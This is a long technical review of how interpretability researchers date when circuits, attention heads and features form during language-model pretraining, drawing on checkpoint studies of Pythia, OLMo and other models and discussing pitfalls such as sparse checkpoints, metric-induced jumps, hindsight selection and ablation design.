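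A wide gap between checkpoints matters most when the question is which of two structures appeared first. Many heads in trained models become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In Pythia 1B, the induction circuit and the first sizeable group of sinks appeared between the same two checkpoints, so Xu's series doesn't show which came first. In OLMo 1B, induction clearly came first. Three heads had passed the induction threshold by 23 billion tokens, whereas only 7.4% of heads were sinks at 117 billion tokens.

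If a structure is already present in the earliest public checkpoint, the checkpoints give only an upper bound on when it formed. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads, so they can only be dated to before that point. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models give to right and wrong word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the right forms began to gain probability by about 100 million tokens (roughly step 48). The paper could not date the same onset in OLMo 3, because its developers released no checkpoints from that early.

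### Induction heads, a bump in the loss and better use of context

The founding example of this kind of dating is still Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study of 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured 200 checkpoints for each of twelve small models but only 14 or 15 for each of the six large ones. In every model with more than one layer, several things changed in the same short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens.

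Induction heads, as measured by prefix matching, formed in this window, and the models also got much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, which is a flawed measure of in-context learning but an easy one to track. The gap was under 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. This means that the probability given to the correct token was typically less than 1.2 times as high at the later position before the window, and about 1.5 times as high after it. More than three-quarters of the final gap appeared in the window. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump there, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and never gained much from context.

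Predictions on individual tokens make the link more convincing. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text, after it passed through the window. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would cause this mistake, but a general improvement in the model would not obviously do so.

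Still, as Olsson and colleagues stressed, events that share a date need not cause one another. With 15 checkpoints, two unrelated changes can easily fall between the same two checkpoints. A common cause is also possible. An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to prepare its input, so the window may be when the model first learns to combine heads across layers. This would produce induction heads and many other mechanisms at once, and the others might account for much of the better use of context. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) calls the shared timing an "interesting coincidence".

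Changes in the training settings can also make events coincide. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay (a setting that keeps shrinking the weights) that would explain the window. But weight decay did change just after the window, at about 5 billion tokens, and one of their measures of the heads bends visibly at that point. Using that bend to date a structure would have given the date of the settings change instead.

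Timing is stronger evidence when little else happens at the same time. Early training is crowded, as work on features has since shown.

### Dating features that have no fixed address

A head is easy to follow because it occupies the same block of weights at every checkpoint. A *feature* is harder to follow because it is a direction in the model's activations, and that direction can rotate during training. Each feature tracks some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most features in Pythia turned so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly at right angles. A researcher who extracted a separate list of features at each checkpoint would have no reliable way to match the lists.

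A *crosscoder* gets around this by fitting one dictionary of features to several checkpoints at once. It approximates the activations of checkpoint $c$ on a text $x$ as

$$\hat{a}_c(x) = b_c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_{i,c}$$

where $b_c$ is a constant, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $w_{i,c}$ is the feature's direction at that checkpoint. The activity $f_i(x)$ is the same for all checkpoints, and only the direction differs. The fitting process rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features in proportion to the length of their directions. If feature $i$ doesn't help to reconstruct checkpoint $c$, the penalty shrinks $w_{i,c}$ towards zero. The length of $w_{i,c}$ therefore works as a score for how strongly the feature is present, and the rest of the dating procedure carries over.

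Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and another of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each, including all 20 before step 10,000. Some features existed in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens of training. Before that, the models were mainly learning how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs. Because so many of the features a crosscoder can find in these models start forming at nearly the same time, a feature that starts forming when a new ability appears is not necessarily related to that ability.

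Later dates are more informative. On sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Across 100 features, those a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

One of Ge and colleagues' dates seems to conflict with Xu's. In Pythia-6.9B, features for the preceding token arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Xu found strong induction heads in Pythia 1B by step 1,000. The models differ in size, but the bigger difference is probably in what the two methods measure. Xu scored a head's attention on random tokens, whereas Ge and colleagues looked in one layer for features that become active on the second occurrence of a token and help predict what follows it. A head could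 follow the general induction rule long before the layer held many such features.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, wanted to know when a feature starts to matter for a task, which is closer to a reliance date. They fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They then estimated how much ablating each feature would hurt the model's choice between right and wrong verb forms, and expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total:

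$$r_{i,c} = \frac{|E_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{i,c'}|}$$

where $E_{i,c}$ is the estimated effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. In Pythia 1B, a feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "reaction", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. Accuracy had risen from about 50% to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, so the features behind the behaviour kept changing long after the behaviour had settled. In BLOOM, separate features for individual languages gave way to features shared between them.

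With only three checkpoints, the brackets are very wide. A feature that matters only at 286 billion tokens could have started to matter at any point after 4 billion, which covers almost all of training. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on which checkpoints they chose. The shares also don't show how large an effect is, since a feature that barely matters at one checkpoint and not at all at the others gets a share of 1. The researchers guarded against this by looking only at the features with the largest effects.

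Crosscoders also introduce hindsight, because they compute the activity $f_i(x)$ from all the checkpoints together, so a late checkpoint can largely determine when a feature counts as active. If a feature's direction has some length at an early checkpoint, the feature helps to reconstruct the activations there, but the early model may not have used it. A crosscoder may also fail to match a feature with a crude early version that was active on different texts, and that version might appear in the dictionary as a separate feature that later died out.

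### Jumps that come from the metric

A date is most impressive when the curve jumps, but the way a researcher marks the answers can create a jump. Take a task with a five-token answer that gets credit only if every token is right. Suppose the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily over five checkpoints, and treat the tokens as independent:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
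| Each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| All five right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

With a threshold of 50% on complete answers, the ability "arises" between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, though the model improved just as much in every other interval. Rylan Schaeffer and co-workers made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues found support for it in checkpoints of OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion weights. On six tasks where bigger finished models did suddenly better, performance improved smoothly, if noisily, during training.

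This argument explains some jumps, but not all. Olsson and colleagues found their window in the loss and in shares of attention, which are both continuous measures. Ge and colleagues also used a continuous score, and found that some features appeared abruptly while others built up slowly. If users need complete answers, a late, steep rise in complete answers does show when the model became useful to them, but it is a poor guide to when the machinery formed.

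Xia and colleagues reported no sudden transitions in anything they examined, and contrasted this with the induction-head result. The two findings may not conflict, because much of their analysis of individual tokens starts after 10% of training, or 30 billion tokens. If OPT went through a similar transition at a similar point in training, it ended long before that.

Too few checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. Xu describes the spread of attention sinks in OLMo 1B as a sharp transition because the share of heads with sinks rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between one checkpoint and the next. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, nearly half the length of Pythia's training run. Xu concedes that the real change could have been smoother.

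### Progress before the behaviour changes

A circuit can begin to form well before the network's behaviour changes. In *grokking*, a small network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new examples right. Neel Nanda and co-workers analysed one such network, trained on modular addition, and showed in 2023 that the circuit for the general solution had been growing well before the sudden improvement. Dating the circuit by accuracy on new examples would therefore have placed its origin too late.

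Xu's data contain a possible example in a language model. Xu measured each head's induction score and also the variety of its output over 2,000 test sequences, expressed as the approximate number of independent directions the output uses. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, while the head still had no preference for the correct token. In all ten of the final induction heads that Xu checked in the three models, the number rose before the preference appeared.

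Xu puts the lead at about twelvefold, comparing 0.54 billion tokens with the 6.3 billion at which the induction score was first above its threshold of 50. But each event happened somewhere between two checkpoints. The variety rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the induction score passed 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the ratio could be anything from 2 to 47.

It is also unclear what the early signal was progress towards. The variety of output also rises in heads that later become attention sinks, two to four checkpoints beforehand, and Xu warns that it doesn't identify induction heads. In this head, it fell by half before rising again. The network in the grokking study was small enough to identify the algorithm developing inside it, but in Pythia the early signal shows only that the head had begun to do something.

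### Steps, tokens, compute or loss

"Earlier" can also depend on the clock. Training steps are a bad clock for comparing models, because batch sizes differ. Tokens are better, and many papers give dates as a percentage of training. Xu's three models show how much this matters:

| Model | First checkpoint with three induction heads | Share of that model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 2.1% |
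| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 0.8% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens or earlier | 0.4% |

Pythia's heads formed first if we count tokens, but last if we count the percentage of training completed. OLMoE's may have formed after even fewer tokens, since nobody can check before 20 billion tokens. The percentage depends on how long the developers kept training after the heads formed. That length can't have affected when the heads formed unless a schedule tied to the planned length changed the early steps.

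Xia and colleagues compared OPT models of different sizes using four measures of training progress. They tracked the models' average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in the prompt. Larger models were more accurate at the same number of tokens or steps. At the same amount of computation, smaller models were more accurate, except for the very smallest. At the same perplexity, models of all sizes had nearly the same accuracy. Whether larger models learn these tasks earlier therefore depends on how training progress is measured.

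Perplexity seems the natural choice for comparing sizes within a family such as OPT, whose models share their data and tokens, but perplexities aren't comparable between models with different data or tokens. Matching models by loss is also somewhat circular if better use of context lowers the loss, as it did in Olsson and colleagues' models, because it partly matches them by the ability in question. A researcher who wants to know which training examples were responsible for the ability needs to count steps, because the data are ordered by step.

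### Heads that vanished before the end

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to pick out the important heads in the finished model and trace their scores back through earlier checkpoints. This saves work, but it excludes heads that were important earlier in training and no longer are by the end. Xu did the analysis both with and without this selection, so the data show what it leaves out.

The induction circuit looks settled early when its final heads are traced back through the checkpoints. Two-thirds of the heads in each final circuit had passed the threshold within about the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Xu then scored every head afresh at every checkpoint and compared the first set of heads to pass with the final set. The overlap, meaning the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE.

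In OLMo, the low overlap came from heads that joined late. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also dropped out. OLMoE's two best induction heads at its first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end, so a graph of the final circuit's history would omit both. Crosscoder features seem more durable. In Ge and colleagues' smaller model, most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) came from step 1,000 or later, so these features lasted nearly to the end. Both results can be true, because a feature can persist in a layer while the heads that supply it change.

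Xu ablated three attention heads in Pythia that had lost their induction scores by the end of training. Removing them at 6 billion tokens cut accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, no more than removing random heads from the same layers. All three had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, however, one head still contributed to induction after losing its induction score, so a fall in the score doesn't prove that a head has left the circuit.

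Xu had only one training run of each model, and which heads survive probably varies from run to run. But scoring every head at every checkpoint, including heads that look irrelevant at the end of training, avoids the bias without extra runs.

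## Finding and ablating circuits at every checkpoint

Xu ablated three fading heads at two checkpoints. Other researchers have ablated whole circuits at many more checkpoints. Their results show when a model starts to rely on a part, which can be long after a measurement first detects that part.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) followed Pythia 1B through all 154 checkpoints on a task in which the model must close nested brackets in the right order. At each checkpoint they fitted probes, which are linear formulas that estimate a quantity from the model's activations. At step 0, with the weights still random, a probe could already recover the nesting depth with an $R^2$ of 0.864. An untrained network evidently preserves enough of its input for a probe to work out the depth, so using this probe to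 date when the model first represents nesting depth would give a date before any training. Training raised the $R^2$ of a second probe, for the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, from 0.034 at step 0 to 0.558 at step 2,000, but only an intervention can show that the model uses this information to choose a bracket.

### Extracting a circuit from each checkpoint

Ji and colleagues ablated each of Pythia 1B's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks at every checkpoint, which makes 22,176 combinations. Testing every connection between components this way would take far longer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a faster estimate called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. At each checkpoint they went through four steps:

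1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should say "Mary". In the corrupted version Mary gives the drink.
2. Estimate, for every edge, how much the model's performance would change if that edge carried its signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Rank the edges by the size of this effect, whether it helps or harms.
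4. Find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carry corrupted signals.

The estimate for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L(x_k)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the task loss with respect to $v$'s input. The $x_k$ are $m$ points on a straight line from the corrupted prompt to the original. Inside the model words are lists of numbers, so a point halfway between "John" and "Mary" exists even though no text corresponds to it.

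Averaging the gradient over several points keeps the method from overlooking a head whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a head outputs 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and later layers respond to its output only up to 2.5. Swapping the output would change the result by 2.5, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give the head no importance. The gradients at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by the difference of 4 gives 2, which is much closer to the true effect. Computing all the scores takes a fixed number of runs whatever the model's size, so Tigges and colleagues could repeat the search at every checkpoint. Patching edges one at a time is more accurate but too slow for that.

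They chose four simple tasks that even small models can learn:

| Task | Example prompt | Preferred continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
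| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

The first task is the one with Mary and John from the ablation studies of GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and extracted circuits from those with up to 2.8 billion.

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had found in other models. The greater-than skill emerged immediately afterward. Successor heads, which make the next item in a sequence more likely ("Friday" after "Thursday"), appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the prompt, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved at the name task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned this task fastest, while the two largest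 learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-weight model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how fast the necessary heads can form may determine how fast models learn.

### Circuits from before the skill

The 80% threshold in the last step is relative to the model's performance at that checkpoint. If the model scores the right name only 0.05 higher than the wrong one at some early step, then any set of edges that yields a difference of 0.04 passes, and many sets might do so by accident. Tigges and colleagues therefore warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance generally mean little.

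They scored heads for name-moving and similar behaviour only if the heads belonged to the circuit at that checkpoint, which weakens one of their arguments about timing. A head that copied names before the model could do the task might not have been counted, so the close match between when the heads and the skill appear is partly built into their method. Their patching experiments are better evidence that the heads matter to the skill once it exists.

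Li and Subramani ran into the same difficulty in OLMo-2 1B. They extracted a circuit for each example of a task and measured *reuse*, the share of an example's circuit that consists of components found in at least half of the examples. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining. Reuse compares different examples at one checkpoint and doesn't measure whether a circuit survives to the next, so the decline doesn't show that circuits formed early and then broke down. The model's accuracy also stayed around chance for most of training, which made the ablations hard to interpret. The components that recurred across examples early on may have been ones the model needed for any text.

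Ablating early checkpoints is still informative when the model fails in a consistent way, because ablations can reveal what makes the failures consistent.

### Copying before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found such a failure on the name task. For a period early in training, Pythia models give the repeated name, "John", a higher probability than the right one. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. Nine more training runs of that model, with a different random seed, data order or starting weights, all fell below chance too, to an average of 28%. Meanwhile, the model's predictions of ordinary text improved, with its loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

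To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin first looked for heads that were making the answer worse. They chose a set of these heads using one group of prompts, then tested it on prompts with different names and sentence patterns. In the test, they replaced each head's final output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the lead by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million and 0.38 in the 1-billion. When they changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name, which showed that the heads were copying names from the prompt, including the wrong one.

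The finished models have other heads that make the repeated name a less likely answer. Dahiya and Blondin picked the most important of these in each finished model and traced it back through the checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, it is head 9 of layer 8. This head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, when the model was most often wrong, and 85% at step 3,000, so its onset bracket is 4.2 to 6.3 billion tokens.

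Tracing a head back from the finished model has the drawback that Xu's data exposed, since some other head might have suppressed names earlier and then stopped. A second experiment gets around much of this. The researchers took the suppressing head's final weights and put them into the same head at the worst checkpoint, leaving the rest of the young model alone:

| Model | Worst checkpoint | Lead there | Lead with the transplanted head | Share of the gap to the final lead closed |
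|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | Step 2,000 | −0.70 | +1.88 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | Step 1,000 | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% |

Transplanting one mature head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three young models, so any other suppression they had was too weak to do this alone. The transplant also suggests that at least some of the machinery that marks a name as repeated forms before the head that acts on it, because a mature head can only work in a young model that already supplies the input it needs.

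The copying heads probably lowered the loss on ordinary text, where a name that has just appeared is quite likely to appear again. They look like a failure only because the task is narrow, and their original function may have had nothing to do with choosing between two people in a shop. The experiments didn't measure this, and they don't explain why copying came first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order. The nine extra runs make it unlikely that one particular ordering of the documents was the cause, but the general statistics of the text could still be responsible.

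Related reversals occur in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo 1B. Disrupting information about the repetition helped each model early in training but did great harm at the end. The early benefit in OLMo was tiny, with the intervention raising the lead by 0.04 at the early checkpoint and lowering it by 5.1 at the last.

At its worst checkpoint, Pythia 160M favors the wrong answer, so a search for a circuit that recovers 80% of the model's performance would be a search for one that reproduces 80% of that preference. The resulting circuit might be a real mechanism in the model, but it would not be an early version of the circuit that later solves the task.

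### Heads come and go

Attention heads in the Pythia models kept changing their behaviour after the models had learned the tasks. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, while head 0 of layer 11 showed more of it. Task performance stayed level throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help explain this, but they did not test that explanation.

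They did test whether the method of solving the name task changed along with the heads. In the finished 160-million model it has three steps:

1. Induction heads register that "John" has occurred before.
2. A second group, which the literature calls S-inhibition heads, uses this to steer the name-movers away from "John".
3. The name-movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

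At each checkpoint, the researchers reselected the heads of each type. A head had to score above 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour, and ablating it had to reduce the model's lead. To calculate each type's share of the effect on the next step, they ablated all its heads together, routing the effect only through that step, and divided the result by the effect of ablating everything that feeds the step. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They didn't shift dramatically when individual heads dropped out. They were also high in models up to 2.8 billion weights, although the larger models use an additional type of head to detect the repeated name.

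This is good evidence that the model kept using these three steps, but it doesn't cover all of training. The measurements begin only once every type of head is in the circuit, so they may not include the period when copying was ahead of suppression. Because the share is just over 50%, heads that the three-step description omits could also contribute substantially.

Some heads not only leave a circuit but begin to get in its way. Ji and colleagues recorded how much ablating each of three heads in layer 7 of Pythia 1B reduced the model's preference for the right bracket over a wrong one:

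| Ablated head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Head 4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

A negative number means the model did better without the head. By step 32,000, removing head 4 or head 5 improved the result. Head 4 had already been harmful at step 3,000 and helpful again at step 5,000, so it didn't simply go from helpful to harmful. The effects are also fairly small, and they come from zero ablation, which can itself do damage. A negative score doesn't prove that a head has left the circuit. The last three MLP blocks belong to the bracket circuit and work against the right answer even in the finished model, much like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

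Ablating heads one at a time can also give a badly wrong date. The eight heads of the first layer have overlapping functions, so the others can largely compensate when one is ablated. At step 32,000, the effects of ablating them singly added up to only 0.08, but ablating all eight at once had an effect of 2.80. By the end of training, the two figures were 1.33 and 1.56. With a reliance threshold of 0.5, the joint test gives an onset bracket of 2.1 to 17 billion tokens, because the joint effect rose from below zero at step 1,000 to 1.38 at step 8,000. The sum of the single effects doesn't pass 0.5 until between 67 and 134 billion tokens, probably because the heads became less able to compensate for one another in that later bracket.

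Ji and colleagues hoped to detect such changes without ablating anything. Singular learning theory describes a trained network by how its loss changes as its weights move away from their trained values. If a component contributes more to the predictions, its weights should have less room to change before the loss rises. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in how sensitive the predictions were to a component's weights tracked changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for overall trends. But comparing each component's sensitivity with the *typical* component's ablation effect gave 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects changes across the whole model. A different measure, the sensitivity to slightly scaling a component's output, tracked that component's own effect almost perfectly (0.97), but this is less impressive because scaling down an output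 is a small ablation.

### The order of the parts in a circuit for in-context learning

Ablation can also help to order the parts of a larger mechanism. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and then give a new sentence to label. In three finished models of three to four billion weights, they found that middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence onto the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads attend to labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. This copying depends on a signal that some label has occurred twice. Without that signal, the reader heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing in particular.

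They then looked for three stages in OLMo-2 checkpoints, using 30 prompts at each:

| Model | Copies a repeated label | Mostly gives no label when none repeats | Picks the label by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | By 21 billion tokens | 315 to 839 billion | Not by 4 trillion |
| OLMo-2 7B | By 42 billion tokens | By 42 billion | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order, from left to right in the table. Neither model shows the full sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first two stages were both present at the earliest checkpoint, so their order in that model is unknown. The 1-billion-parameter model never reached the third stage. They inferred the order by combining the two models' histories, which assumes that both models develop alike.

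Only the first stage has been tested causally. At the 1-billion-parameter model's first checkpoint, ablating 16 heads that detect repeated tokens changed the right label's lead from +0.11 to −1.96. The dates for the other two stages come from the models' answers, and a model may give no label on a prompt because it has developed the gate or for some unrelated reason. In the trained 1-billion-parameter model, ablating the repeat detectors raised the share of such prompts that received a label from 17% to 73%, the opposite of what happened in Qwen3-4B, the model Gao and Gao studied most closely. The gate may therefore work differently in the 1-billion-parameter model, or it may not be the same gate.

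Gao and Gao also argue that the parts depend on one another in this order, since a model cannot gate copying before it can copy. That is reasonable for the first two stages, but it doesn't explain why the gate should come before the readers. In one of their own experiments, a small transformer trained from scratch learned to pick labels by class without developing a gate, which suggests that this order isn't necessary.

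### When represented information is enough

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular part of the model. The opposite test keeps a few parts, removes the rest and checks whether the behaviour survives. The 80% rule does this for edges. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) do it for a layer's activations in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* They split the activations into many directions and learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. They then rebuild the activations from the weighted directions, put the rebuilt activations back into the model and run it on new text. If the predictions stay nearly the same, the selected directions are *functionally sufficient* at that layer and checkpoint.

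What counts as sufficient depends on what the selection has to preserve. Across seven models, with eight checkpoints each, selections trained to reproduce the activations themselves typically kept 73.0% of the available weight. Selections trained to preserve the model's predictions kept 6.6%, at a cost of 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The rebuilt activations in the second case were barely closer to the originals than a constant average would have been. Bernas and colleagues explain how this is possible with an approximation for small errors:

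$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{\lambda}\,R$$

Here $R$ is the squared error in the activations and $\bar{\lambda}$ is how sensitive the rest of the model is to errors in those directions. An error with $R = 100$ and $\bar{\lambda} = 0.0001$ changes the predictions by 0.005, but one with $R = 1$ and $\bar{\lambda} = 0.1$ changes them by 0.05. The rebuilt activations in these experiments are too inaccurate for the formula to be exact, but it shows why the amount of information in a layer is a poor guide to how much of it the model uses.

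In principle, this method can identify the first checkpoint at which a small part of what a layer represents is enough for the behaviour, which neither a probe nor an ablation can do. However, it has the same problem at early checkpoints as circuit finding does. The selected part is judged by whether it preserves the model's own predictions at that checkpoint, and a barely trained model's predictions hardly depend on the text, so almost any selection should preserve them. To date a particular skill, a researcher would have to look only at checkpoints where the model has the skill and find what is sufficient for it.

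Bernas and colleagues also tested whether directions from an earlier checkpoint could replace those of the final model. Accuracy typically fell by 2.7 points, which suggests that earlier checkpoints already held much of what the final model uses. But the researchers had to train a translation between the two sets of directions, and the translation may partly explain why accuracy fell so little.

### Whether it is still the same circuit

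Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as a particular set of components and connections, so by their definition a circuit doesn't survive when its heads change, even if its method stays the same. Yet they conclude that an analysis of a finished model is likely to hold for other stages of training, which is true only of the method. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that a finished circuit can hide an earlier arrangement with quite different effects. The two conclusions are compatible because the first concerns the method after it has formed, and the earlier arrangement came before that.

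The choice of definition changes the date. For the name task in Pythia 160M, three definitions give three answers:

| What counts as the circuit | Earliest date, in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Heads that copy names from the prompt to the answer | By 4.2 billion, while the answer is usually wrong |
| Copying together with strong suppression of the repeated name | 4.2 to 6.3 billion |
| The exact set of name-moving heads in the finished model | 30 billion or later, after head 6 of layer 4 had dropped out |

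The last date is at least seven times the first. A looser description of the method gives an earlier date, and in this case a loose enough description dates the circuit earlier than the skill.

Measuring overlap still requires choosing when to count two circuits as the same, such as when half of their components match. But Li and Subramani ran two extraction methods on the same finished models and found that the circuits for a given task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. To interpret a low overlap between two checkpoints as turnover, researchers first need to know how much the circuits would differ if they repeated the extraction at a single checkpoint with new prompts.

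Which definition to use depends on what the date is for. Finding when Pythia began to solve the name task by its final method requires the date of the method, and whether a head was replaced matters little. A head's original function has to be determined separately for each head, because training strengthens particular weights and a replacement head has its own training history. When head 0 of layer 11 took on more of the successor role late in training, Pythia 160M had been able to do the greater-than task for most of its training. The first appearance of the skill therefore can't explain the change, which may have happened because another head was losing that role.

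## Evidence that a component changed its function during training

Head 0 of layer 11 in Pythia 160M may have had another function before it took on more of the successor role, or it may have done very little. Only the first would be repurposing, and a rising successor score is consistent with either.

### What a claim of repurposing must show

A researcher who says that training repurposed a component has to establish four things:

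1. The component is the same at both dates, which is easier to establish for an attention head than for a feature.
2. The earlier function mattered. Ablating the component at the early checkpoint made the model worse at something.
3. The later function matters, by the same kind of test at the later checkpoint.
4. The two are continuous. Training altered a working mechanism, and did not wipe it out and build something unrelated in the same weights.

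Xu's three fading heads in Pythia 1B meet the first two conditions, since ablating them early in training damaged induction. They later became attention sinks, but the later ablations tested only induction, so they don't show whether the heads did anything useful as sinks or were just vestiges.

By contrast, the name-suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin transplanted in Pythia 160M clearly matters in the finished model but has no visible earlier function. At step 512 it gave the repeated name only 4.7% of its attention, and that share kept falling until just before the head began suppressing names. This is weak evidence that the head started out idle, because a head that gives repeated names little attention may be doing something else, and researchers can only rule out the functions they test for.

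### Two scores for every head

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reported the best-known candidate for repurposing in language models. Yin and Steinhardt investigated whether induction heads or function-vector heads let a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They gave two scores to every attention head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

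The induction score is a slightly modified version of Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score. Yin and Steinhardt computed it on inputs in which a random 50-token string appears twice, and averaged it over 1,000 such strings.

The function-vector score comes from activation patching. For the task of naming a country's capital, it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples, such as "Peru: Lima" and "Japan: Tokyo", followed by a new country. Record $\bar{a}_h$, the average output of head $h$.
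2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples read "Peru: Tokyo" and "Japan: Lima" and no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with and without $\bar{a}_h$ in place of the head's own output, and compare the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If inserting the head's average output raises the probability of the correct capital from 5% to 30%, the head scores 0.25 on that prompt. The final score is an average over 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks. It measures the head's effect on the answer, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends.

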